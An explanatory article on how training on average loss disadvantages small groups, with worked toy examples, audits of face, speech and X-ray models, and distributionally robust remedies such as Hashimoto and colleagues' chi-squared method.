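# How training on average loss disadvantages minority groups, and the group-robust remedies

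## How average loss treats a small group

Machine learning produces a prediction rule from examples instead of relying on a person to write it. A developer collects inputs with their correct outputs, such as recordings with transcripts or patient records with diagnoses, and chooses a type of formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer then runs a search for parameter values that give small errors on those examples. The resulting formula is the model. Few settings of the parameters suit every example at once, so the search reduces a single number, usually the average error over all the examples, with each example counted equally.

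A model's average loss can be low while its errors on some people are high. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) called this pattern representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and gave the example of speech recognisers with high overall accuracy but high error rates on minority accents. Speakers with such an accent contribute few of the recordings, so a model that fits them badly can still have the lowest average loss. Since the late 2010s researchers have tried training methods that compute each group's loss separately and reduce the highest one. How much these methods can help depends on why the model does badly on a group, and training on average loss is only sometimes the reason.

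### Risk, group risk and worst-group risk

A loss function gives a number for how wrong a prediction is, with zero for a perfect one. For numerical predictions, the loss is commonly the squared or absolute difference between the prediction and the right answer. A model's risk is its expected loss on a random member of the population. Developers have only a sample of that population, so they choose the model with the lowest mean loss over the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) credit ERM to Vladimir Vapnik's 1991 work and describe it as still a common choice for models that predict patients' outcomes from different combinations of medical tests.

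Now divide the population into groups that do not overlap. The group risk R₁ is the expected loss on a member of group 1, R₂ the expected loss on a member of group 2, and so on, and p₁, p₂ and the rest are the groups' shares of the population. Picking a random person amounts to picking a group with probability equal to its share and then a person inside it, so for any model

R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₖRₖ.

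Average loss implicitly weights each group's risk by the group's share of the examples. If a group has 10% of the examples, cutting its risk by 0.9 lowers the average exactly as much as cutting the risk of the other 90% by 0.1. Worst-group risk is the largest of the group risks, regardless of group size.

"Average" loss can also mean an average over groups, with each group counting once whatever its size. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, call this the "utilitarian" objective and contrast it with an "egalitarian" one that minimises the worst group's error. With two groups, the utilitarian objective gives a 10% minority half the weight instead of a tenth.

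### One number for two groups

Hashimoto and colleagues use a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. The model outputs a single number, the same for everyone, much as a building might have one thermostat setting. Suppose the right number is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the remaining 10%, and the loss is squared distance. For an output θ the average is

R(θ) = 0.9(θ + 1)² + 0.1(θ − 1)².

The slope of the average loss is 2θ + 1.6, so the minimum is at θ = −0.8. The majority is 0.2 away from this value and has a loss of 0.04, while the minority is 1.8 away and has a loss of 3.24, which is 81 times as large. The average loss is 0.36.

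The minority accounts for 0.324 of that 0.36, or nine tenths, so the average does reflect the minority's errors. The answer stays at −0.8 because moving it in either direction would raise the average. A shift to −0.7, for example, lowers each minority member's loss by 0.35 and raises each majority member's loss by 0.05. The decrease per person is seven times the increase, but the majority is nine times as large, so the average rises from 0.36 to 0.37.

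Minimising worst-group risk instead gives θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. The minority has the larger loss below zero and the majority has it above zero, so moving θ in either direction raises the larger loss. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, while the majority's rises from 0.04 to 1. The average rises from 0.36 to 1, nearly three times as high.

The gap under average-loss training widens as the minority shrinks. If the minority's share is p, average loss is lowest at θ = 2p − 1, where the minority's loss is 4(1 − p)². That is 1.96 for a 30% minority and 3.92 for a 1% minority. The θ that minimizes worst-group loss is 0 for every p. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes the same effect in linear regression, where ERM yields a model closer to the majority's own best fit as the minority's fraction of the training sample falls.

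With absolute distance as the loss, deleting the minority from the data would not change the best θ. Between −1 and +1, moving θ to the right adds as much distance for the majority as it removes for the minority, and the majority has nine times the weight. The average loss is therefore lowest at θ = −1, where the loss is 0 for the majority, 2 for the minority and 0.2 on average. Hashimoto and colleagues report this result for a 10% minority and note that any majority, however slight, puts the best θ at −1. Under squared loss, the minority keeps some influence because a point's pull on θ grows with its distance. How much a small group counts thus depends partly on the choice of loss function, which looks purely technical.

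An obvious fix is to change the groups' weights by hand. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) consider one model for two groups, one of which makes up 90% of the population. They write that the natural choice is to give that group's error a weight of 0.9, but that a designer who does not want the smaller group overshadowed could set the two weights equal. In the toy problem with squared loss, equal weights give θ = 0, which is also the value that minimizes the worst group's loss. This match depends on the symmetry of the example. With absolute loss, equal weights make every θ from −1 to +1 equally good.

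Neither −0.8 nor 0 can be changed to help one group without hurting another. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof that this holds for average-loss training in general. If some other model had lower risk for one group and no higher risk for any other, its average risk, weighted by each group's share, would be lower than that of the model with the lowest average risk, a contradiction. The average-loss model is therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative of the same type helps one group without hurting another. In the toy problem, every number between −1 and +1 is Pareto-efficient.

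Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proved that when the set of available models and the group risks are both convex, every Pareto-efficient model minimises a weighted sum of the group risks for some choice of weights. Convexity here means, roughly, that blending two models gives another available model whose risks are no higher than the blend of theirs. Training on average loss selects the model whose weights match each group's share of the training data. Anyone who prefers another Pareto-efficient model has to justify raising the loss for some groups to lower it for others.

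### When the conflict disappears

The toy model had to give everyone the same number. Suppose instead that it receives an input that reveals each person's group. It can then output −1 for the majority and +1 for the minority, which reduces both losses to zero. The 90:10 weighting no longer matters because reducing one group's loss no longer increases the other's.

In practice, inputs rarely identify a person's group this clearly. If each person carries a mark that names the right group nine times out of ten, then 82 of 100 people carry the majority mark, 81 of them correctly, and the output that minimizes their average loss is about −0.98. The other 18 carry the minority mark, but nine of them actually belong to the majority, so the output that minimizes their average loss is 0. A minority member with the correct mark still gets 0 instead of +1, because even a small error rate in a large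 group produces many mislabelled people. The table gives the squared losses in all three situations.

| Input available | Objective | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| None | Worst group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mark, 90% reliable | Average | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Mark, 90% reliable | Worst group | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Mark, fully reliable | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

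Even with no change of objective, the imperfect mark lowers the minority's loss from 3.24 to 1.29. It also reduces how much the worst-group answer adds to the average loss, from 0.64 to 0.14.

Martinez and colleagues derived the general form of this for classifiers, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted model. At each input x, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is an average of the best predictions for each group, with each group counted in proportion to its weight times how common x is among its members. The weights have no effect at x if x occurs in only one group or if the best prediction there is the same for every group. So the conflict disappears when the inputs reveal the group, and also when group membership makes no difference to the outcome once the inputs are known. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk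 Minimization Coincide?*, sought to explain why sophisticated models often performed equally well for the worst-off group under either kind of training. They proved that the two objectives give that group the same performance if the class of models is expressive enough and the group is recoverable from the inputs.

Developers cannot always arrange this. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and Fallah and colleagues note that it is commonly read as also ruling out separate models for different groups. Other inputs may still carry much of the same information, and a flexible model can then tell the groups apart without the label. A simple model, such as a straight line fitted to everyone, may not be able to use that information.

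A very flexible model can reach zero loss on every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) observe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such a model is optimal for both the average and the worst group, so changing the objective cannot reduce its training loss further. The model can still fail on new people from a small group because it had few examples of them to learn from. Giving those examples more weight is a poor substitute for having more of them. *Representation Matters* (2021), a study of how many training examples to collect from each group, warns that large weights on a severely underrepresented group can make the resulting estimates highly variable. Fallah and colleagues similarly distinguish a group's weight in the objective, which expresses how much its errors matter, from its share of the sample, which determines how much information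 there is about it.

Weighting all examples equally hurts a minority only when the groups compete for limited model capacity or limited data. The model may have to use one output or one simple formula for people who need different ones. The minority may also have too few examples to determine a rule for them, so the majority's examples fill the gap.

A measured gap between two groups can come from the smaller group's low weight in a shared model, as at θ = −0.8. It can also arise because the smaller group has few examples, so that accidents of the sample decide much of what the model does for it. Or one group's outcomes may be harder to predict, as with patients whose tests carry little information about their outcome and whose loss would stay high under any model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, made a similar division into bias, variance and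 noise. Changing the objective most directly addresses low weight; the other two problems mostly require more examples or more informative inputs.

### One objective from two literatures

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, instead of the expected loss on the distribution that produced the training data. In group DRO, the uncertainty set contains every possible mixture of some specified groups. The loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the mixture contains only the worst group. Minimising the worst loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising worst-group risk.

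In the toy problem, if the minority's share among future users is q, the answer −0.8 has an expected loss of 0.04 + 3.2q, and the answer 0 has an expected loss of 1 whatever q is. The average-loss answer, −0.8, therefore has the lower expected loss until the minority reaches 30% of users. For someone who expects the minority's share to stay near 10%, robustness alone is a weak reason to switch to 0. It is a stronger reason in the clinical setting of Konti and colleagues, where the shares reflect which tests doctors ordered when the data were collected, and that practice may change.

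Minimax fairness requires the highest group risk to be as low as possible. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) contrast it with the more familiar requirement that all groups have equal error rates. Martinez and colleagues also require the model to be Pareto-efficient, which matters when several models have the same highest group risk but differ in their risks for the other groups.

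Group DRO and minimax fairness therefore share an objective. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) treats them as two names for one problem, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) places one under robust optimisation and the other under game-theoretic approaches to fairness. The groups tend to differ. Sagawa and colleagues formed groups by crossing the correct label with a feature that is misleading for some examples, such as the background of a bird photograph, whereas in the fairness literature a group is usually a set of people who share a protected attribute such as race or gender. The mathematics does not depend on what the groups represent, so a theorem about one objective holds for the other if the loss and the groups are the same.

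## Measured gaps in face analysis, speech recognition and chest X-rays

A researcher can check whether a product works worse for one group by running it on examples from each group and comparing the error rates. This audit requires no access to the model's code or training data, but without that access it reveals little about why a gap exists. To show that a group's small share of the training data causes its errors, researchers have to train the same model repeatedly with different shares and see how the group's results change. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial face or speech product, but they can with chest X-rays, because hospitals have released large public collections of images.

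### A high average with one badly served group

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled.

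| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the results only by sex or only by skin type would have hidden much of this disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

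The overall figure also depends heavily on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a United States government benchmark, darker women were 4.4% of the people and lighter men were 59.4%. If IBM's error rates for the four groups in the table stayed the same, its overall error on a population with that make-up would be about 5% instead of 12%, but it would still mislabel darker women a third of the time.

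Photograph quality could have produced some of the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the 437 South African members, who had consistent portraits and a wide range of skin types. The services mislabelled between 24% and 36% of the darker women and at most 1.6% of the lighter men or women, although only 91 of the members had lighter skin.

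The tests took place in April and May 2017, and companies replace their models often, so the error rates are no guide to the accuracy of any face product on sale in 2026. They are still good evidence that a system with respectable average accuracy can fail one time in three for some users.

### Speech recognition from 2020 to 2026

Engineers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, drops or inserts divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The 73 Black speakers lived in North Carolina, New York State and Washington, D.C., and the 42 white speakers lived in California. The researchers selected 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker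 gender and clip length.

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and in 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women.

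Because the two groups lived on opposite sides of the country, regional accents may explain part of the difference. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. They tested four commercial services in 2022 on people reading word lists. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers, whom the researchers call ChicanX. Each group had only four speakers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern also varied by service. IBM's had the same 21% error rate for African American and white speakers, but 35% for ChicanX speakers.

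More recent speech recognition models make far fewer errors on some recordings, but the gap remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine publicly downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

| Audit | Speech | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
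|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, five services | Interviews | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, four services | Word lists | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Read sentences | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 | Read sentences | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

The rows use different recordings, so the fall from 35% to 8.45% does not measure progress. Within the 2026 audit, the best model depends on the measure. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest error rate of the nine models for Black speakers but also the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers, because its error rate for white speakers was so low. Someone who wants to minimise worst-group risk would prefer it to OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, while someone who wants equal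 error rates for these two groups would choose Whisper, whose rates for them were nearly equal. Whisper's error rates differed more across all ethnic groups. The highest was 3.13 times the lowest, which implies that some other group had an error rate of only about 3.3%.

Average error can also fall while a small group's error rises. On a separate collection of volunteers' recordings, Whisper's overall error rate fell from 12.6% with the medium version to 11.0% with the larger large-v3, but its error rate on Indian-accented speech rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors on that accent were words nobody had said. Sometimes it looped, as when its transcript of one short sentence repeated "the 1st day of" many times. Indian-accented recordings made up about 3% of the collection. If they were of typical length, the extra errors added less than 0.2 points to the overall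 rate, too little to offset the improvement on the other recordings.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 prominent speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings to see whether accent gaps had changed over time. For each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent, in most cases Mainstream US English, and the accent with the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In one of those two, the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

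This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it may appear. With 16 systems, only a fairly strong correlation with release date would be statistically significant, so a slow improvement could go undetected. The systems also had different aims, and some of their developers were mainly trying to cover more languages. But the results are evidence against the hope that newer and larger models will close the gap without anyone working on it. Metzger and colleagues suggest that one reason is how developers check their models. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports took any account of accent diversity, and developers who don't measure a group's errors won't notice when a new version makes them worse.

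Gaps also appear in current products that answer spoken questions directly instead of producing a transcript. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports an audit of two such products. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly in General American voices and 88.1% in Mandarin-accented voices. The other product's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8% between the same accents. The test voices appear to be synthetic, so the gap for real speakers could be larger or smaller.

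### What the audits leave open

Koenecke and colleagues did more than most auditors to find a cause. The recognisers they tested generally combined an acoustic model, which processes sounds, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. A fault in either model could have produced the gap.

The researchers first checked vocabulary and found that each service's known words covered 98 to 99% of what both groups said. They could not inspect the companies' language models, so they ran three public ones on the human transcripts. All three predicted the Black speakers' word sequences somewhat better, partly, the researchers believe, because those speakers used fewer different words. The researchers then compared 206 pairs of identically worded short phrases, one spoken by a Black person and the other by a white person of the same gender and similar age. The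 services still made roughly twice as many errors on the Black speakers' versions. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from how the services handled pronunciation, rhythm or pitch.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. Consistent with this, error rates rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a clip. In Rochester, where speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to that of the white speakers in Sacramento. But nobody outside the companies knew what the training data contained, and Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* says Koenecke "speculates" that there was a shortage.

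The phrase test locates the fault in the processing of sound, and a shortage of recordings is one of several possible causes. Ginjala and colleagues point to audio compression as another. Among newer models of similar size, those that compressed the audio more heavily before decoding it had wider accent gaps. That comparison involved only three models, which also differed in other ways, so it does not settle the cause either. Many explanations remain open when an auditor can see only a finished model's output.

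The face audit has the same limit, and one of its results fits poorly with an explanation based only on group size. Face++ mislabelled 0.7% of darker men and 6.0% of lighter women, yet lighter women outnumbered darker men in both of the older face collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, in one of them by about seven to one. If Face++ trained its model on a similar mix, the smaller group had the lower error rate. The company did not disclose its training data, so this is a guess, as is the view that error rates were high for darker women because the data contained so few of them.

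Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports the effect of further training an existing recogniser on recordings of African American English picked out by a dialect classifier. The recogniser's error rate on that dialect fell by 7.7% of its earlier value, and its disparity relative to mainstream American English fell by 38.9%, so the extra data helped but most of the disparity remained.

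### Varying the share of women in the training images

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of training images that came from women. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and trained the same kind of neural network to detect 14 diseases, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The total number of images stayed fixed, and men and women contributed equal numbers of images for each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and tested each model on men and women separately.

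They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when 25% of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than under balanced training. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and with a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

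These results support a causal claim because they compare models trained on different shares of women's X-rays and tested on the same women. An audit compares different groups, which can differ in many ways besides their share of the training data. Here the researchers varied that share and kept the number of images and cases equal. Whatever makes women's X-rays easier or harder to read was present under every training mix, so it cannot explain why women's results changed with the mix.

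The experiment cannot separate the effect of a group's share of the data from the effect of its number of examples. With the total fixed, halving the percentage of women also halves the number of women's images. Lower scores for women could therefore come from their low weight in the average loss, from too few images to learn from, or from both.

Larrazabal and colleagues also found no significant difference for either sex between balanced training and training on that sex alone, which points towards lack of information. If men and women had needed conflicting answers from the model, replacing half of the women's images with men's should have worsened results for women, but it had no detectable effect. This is only suggestive, because the loss of women's images and the gain of men's could have offset each other. Chest X-rays show anatomical differences between the sexes, so the result also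 fits the toy problem, in which two groups stop competing once the input reveals which group each person belongs to.

### Gaps that balanced data did not close

A larger share of the training data can improve a group's results without making them equal to another group's. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models on the same two X-ray collections with women supplying 0%, 50% or 100% of the images. They used one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had more than a hundred and could dominate the training. The share of women affected the results for some diseases, sometimes strongly, but for others the models did better on one sex at every ratio. Models trained on the NIH collection detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, better in men even when every training image came from a woman.

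Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, but this does not seem to explain the gap between the sexes. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. Stronger evidence comes from the direction of the gap, which differed between the two collections. The models detected pneumothorax better in women in CheXpert, whereas a fixed biological difference should favour the same sex in both collections.

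The researchers then tested the pneumothorax models trained on each collection on images from the other. A large gap between men and women appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the test data. Software had extracted the diagnoses from written radiology reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that it had often marked sick patients as healthy, especially in the NIH collection. Differences in image quality or in patients' other illnesses could also contribute. If wrong diagnoses in the test set are responsible, some correct predictions are being counted as errors, and no change in the training objective will fix that.

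Training on equal numbers of men and women can even make a model worse. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compares balanced and unbalanced training on two small sets of heart patients' records. In the coronary artery disease data, balancing raised accuracy for women from 85.5% to 89.7% and cut the share of women's cases the models missed from 25% to 5%. In the heart failure data, it lowered accuracy for men from 84.8% to 73.6% and for all patients from 84.2% to 76%. Because there are only a few hundred records, chance may account for part of the difference. The researchers suggest that the signs of heart failure may conflict between men and women, so a model trained on both has to compromise, as the toy model did when it could give everyone only one number.

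## Autocomplete for two dialects: protecting groups without labels

Balancing the training data by sex, as in the X-ray and heart studies, requires a record of each patient's sex. Many developers lack such records for the groups they worry about. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that European Union law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin or political opinions, and that people often withhold such details. A developer may also not know in advance which groups to ask about.

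Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a training method that protects a group without knowing who belongs to it. They assume the population is a mixture of groups, but the developer doesn't know the number of groups, their sizes or which examples come from each. The developer supplies only a lower bound on the smallest group's share, such as 10%. The researchers still aim to keep worst-group risk low, which they justify by the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the most for the worst-off group.

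### Guarding every group above a given size

The method is DRO with an uncertainty set that contains every moderately reweighted version of the population. Suppose a reweighting multiplies the frequency of each kind of example by a factor L, so that L = 2 makes an example twice as common. Frequencies still have to add up to 100%, so L averages 1 over the original population. The chi-squared divergence measures the size of the change by the average squared distance of L from 1:

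D = E[(L − 1)²] = E[L²] − 1.

A chi-squared ball of radius r is the set of all reweightings with D no greater than r.

Looking at one group alone is also a reweighting. If the group makes up a share a of the population, its members become up to 1/a times as common and everyone else disappears, so L never exceeds 1/a. It follows that L² is at most L/a. Since L averages 1, the average of L² is at most 1/a, and so

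D ≤ 1/a − 1.

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this limit is 9, and for a larger group it is lower. A ball of radius 9 therefore contains every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whether its members share a dialect, an age or a trait nobody has recorded. DRO minimises the highest expected loss in the ball, which is an upper bound on the risk of every such group.

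Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger radius, (1/a − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group, because they bound (L − 1)² separately for each example and don't use the fact that L averages 1. Their guarantee still holds, but a ball of radius 81 includes groups as small as 1.2% of the population, so the model is trained for a much wider range of distributions than the developer asked for.

### Ignoring the small losses

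Nobody could check every distribution in the ball one by one. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a formula that replaces this search with a search for one extra number, a threshold η. With the divergence defined as above, the highest expected loss in the ball equals the smallest value, over all choices of η, of

√(1 + r) × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η.

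Here ℓ is the loss on an example, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which ℓ exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't.

This expression is never below the worst-case expected loss in the ball. Under any reweighting L, the expected loss is η plus the average of L(ℓ − η). Replacing ℓ − η with its positive part, (ℓ − η)₊, can only raise that average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of L(ℓ − η)₊ is at most √E[L²] times √E[(ℓ − η)₊²], and E[L²] is at most 1 + r inside the ball. The best choice of η makes the bound exact.

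This objective ignores examples whose loss is below the threshold η and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds η. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 4 counts nine times as much as one with a loss of 2. A developer can fix η, minimise the average of these squares with the usual software, and then try other values of η.

In the toy problem with squared loss, θ = −0.8 gives the majority a loss of 0.04 and the 10% minority a loss of 3.24. With a radius of r = 9 and a threshold of η = 1, the majority contributes nothing because its loss is below the threshold. The minority's loss exceeds the threshold by 2.24, so it contributes √(1 + r) × √(0.1 × 2.24²) = √10 × √(0.1 × 2.24²) = 2.24. Adding η gives 3.24, the minority's loss. Any threshold between the two losses gives the same total. DRO with this radius therefore minimises worst-group risk and returns θ = 0, without any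 information about the groups.

A smaller radius gives a compromise. With r = 1, the worst reweighting raises the minority's share only to 40%. The best answer is then −0.2, where the majority's loss is 0.64 and the minority's is 1.44.

Some papers put a factor of ½ in the divergence, which changes the constant in front of the square root. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the ½ but print √(1 + 2r), the constant for the version with the ½. For a 10% group with their radius, this makes the constant 12.8 instead of 9.1, so the bound is still valid but even looser.

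### When badly served users leave

Many products learn from their own users' data. People who get poor predictions may stop using the product, and their group then supplies fewer examples for the next version and has even less influence on it. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. In their model, each group gains a fixed number of new users every round, and the fraction of existing users who stay falls as their group's loss rises.

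Even groups that start at equal size can become unequal. Suppose half the users are at −1 and half at +1, the loss is squared, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). Average-loss training gives θ = 0, so both groups have a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stays. The researchers' stability test compares how strongly a change in the groups' shares feeds back into their losses, which is 4 here, with how much of this feedback the system can absorb, which is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Because 4 is larger, the equal split is unstable.

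Suppose each group normally has 1,000 users, of whom 368 stay each round while 632 newcomers arrive. If chance makes the groups 1,010 and 990, the best θ moves by 0.01 towards the larger group. A slightly larger share of that group then stays, and a slightly smaller share of the other, so the next round has about 1,011 and 989 users. The difference has grown from 20 users to 22, and at first it keeps growing by about a tenth per round. If the loss is absolute distance, even a slight majority decides θ, and no retention rule can make the balance stable.

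Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a simple classifier for two groups that started with equal size and similar accuracy. Under average-loss training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They proved that no group's share can fall below the assumed minimum as long as the worst expected loss in the ball stays below a certain threshold in every round. That threshold depends on how users respond to errors and how many newcomers each group gets. Developers seldom know either, and the researchers concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

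### The tweet experiment

To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. They trained each system on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. The tweets came from a collection that other researchers had divided by estimated demographic group. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mix, they trained one system on average loss and another with DRO.

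Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects. They clicked letters on an on-screen keyboard and could pick suggested words from a menu. Fifty people tested each system on each dialect, which gave 1,000 responses. Afterwards they rated how happy they were from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers counted those who said yes as users who stay.

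With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

The researchers simulated the changes over time behind these results. They fitted curves to the survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention at every possible mix of dialects, then used the curves to calculate who would stay, how the mix would shift and how satisfied the next round of users would be. They never retrained a system on returning users, because a full online trial would have been too expensive. The experiment is evidence that DRO changed how people rated the suggestions, but only weak evidence about whether real users would have left.

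The ratings have weaknesses. Workers were assigned a dialect at random and may not have spoken it, and the satisfaction question asked how happy they were with the whole paid task, including the keyboard. Satisfaction and retention under DRO were higher for the minority dialect, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Workers' comments suggested that this was because people valued a correctly completed slang word more than a correctly completed common one. Some of the gain may reflect this preference, which the training loss did not measure.

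### Losses that vary within a group

DRO found the minority in the toy problem because everyone in a group had the same loss. Real groups contain easy and hard cases. Suppose that in each of two groups, a tenth of the members have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0. Both groups then have the same risk, 1. But a ball of radius 9 also contains the distribution of only the high-loss members from both groups, whose expected loss is 10. Training would then concentrate on hard cases regardless of group.

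Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed how serious this is for classification. If the loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, the worst distribution in the ball overrepresents the model's errors, regardless of which group they affect. For a chi-squared ball of radius r and an overall error rate of e, the expected loss under that distribution is e + √(r × e(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 1. With a radius of 9, this worst-case loss is about 0.70 both for a model that is wrong for 5% of people in every group and for one that is wrong for half of a 10% minority and nobody else. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss therefore means choosing the one with the fewest errors overall.

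Developers usually train classifiers on a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. Hu and colleagues proved that any solution DRO reaches with such a loss is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. They accept that this can improve robustness in regression, where the same loss is used for training and testing. In classification, they argue, it mostly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

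Hashimoto and colleagues replied that the bound on group risk holds even when it is loose, and that in some examples it is nearly exact. Their simulated classifier also shows that DRO can help when a simple model has to compromise between two groups. But they called the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with high losses may not belong to the demographic groups known to suffer from bias.

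Recent theory supports this caution. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) examines balls defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance. A large ball includes distributions with arbitrarily corrupted inputs or labels inside each group. The worst case then reflects that corruption, so the bound is little help in predicting what happens when the groups' shares change. Group DRO avoids this problem by varying only the shares of named groups, but it needs group labels.

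### Telling a minority from bad data

A mislabelled example often has a high loss, and so does a member of a group that the model serves badly. Robust statistics traditionally reduces the influence of such points, while DRO increases it. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

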